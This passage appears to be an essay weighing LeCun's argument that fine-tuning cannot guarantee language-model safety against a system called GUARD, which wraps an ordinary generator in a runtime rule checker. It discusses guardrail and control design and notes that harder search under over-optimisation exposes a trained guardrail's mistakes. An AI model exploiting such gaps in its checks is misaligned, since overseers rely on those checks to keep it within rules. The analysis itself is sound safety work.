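LeCun's claim that fine-tuning alone can't make a language model safe by design still holds, and GUARD's argument supports it better than his own formula for accumulating errors does. GUARD's argument depends only on the fact that fine-tuning never reduces a probability to exactly zero, so it applies even when errors aren't independent and answers are short. A strict guarantee therefore requires adding something that acts while the system runs, as LeCun has been saying.

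Developers do not have to replace autoregressive models to get control, so the stronger claim is wrong. GUARD uses an ordinary language model as its generator, and the complete system still never breaks a rule that a program can check. When no program can check the rule, LeCun's planner cannot guarantee compliance either, because its guardrail would also have to rely on a trained network. His long-tail argument applies to that network in either design, and the results on over-optimisation suggest that searching harder will expose more of its mistakes.

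LeCun's point about consequences still partly holds. A reward model that scores an answer doesn't predict what will happen when someone acts on it, or when an agent runs a command. Engineers can add a guardrail that makes these predictions, but the system then has one component that proposes actions, another that predicts their effects and a third that scores them. These are the main parts of LeCun's own design, with a language model as the actor. The remaining dispute is whether the system should search over words or over abstract descriptions of the world. LeCun's case for abstract descriptions is much stronger for robots than for agents that write code and send emails, because those agents' candidate actions are already text.
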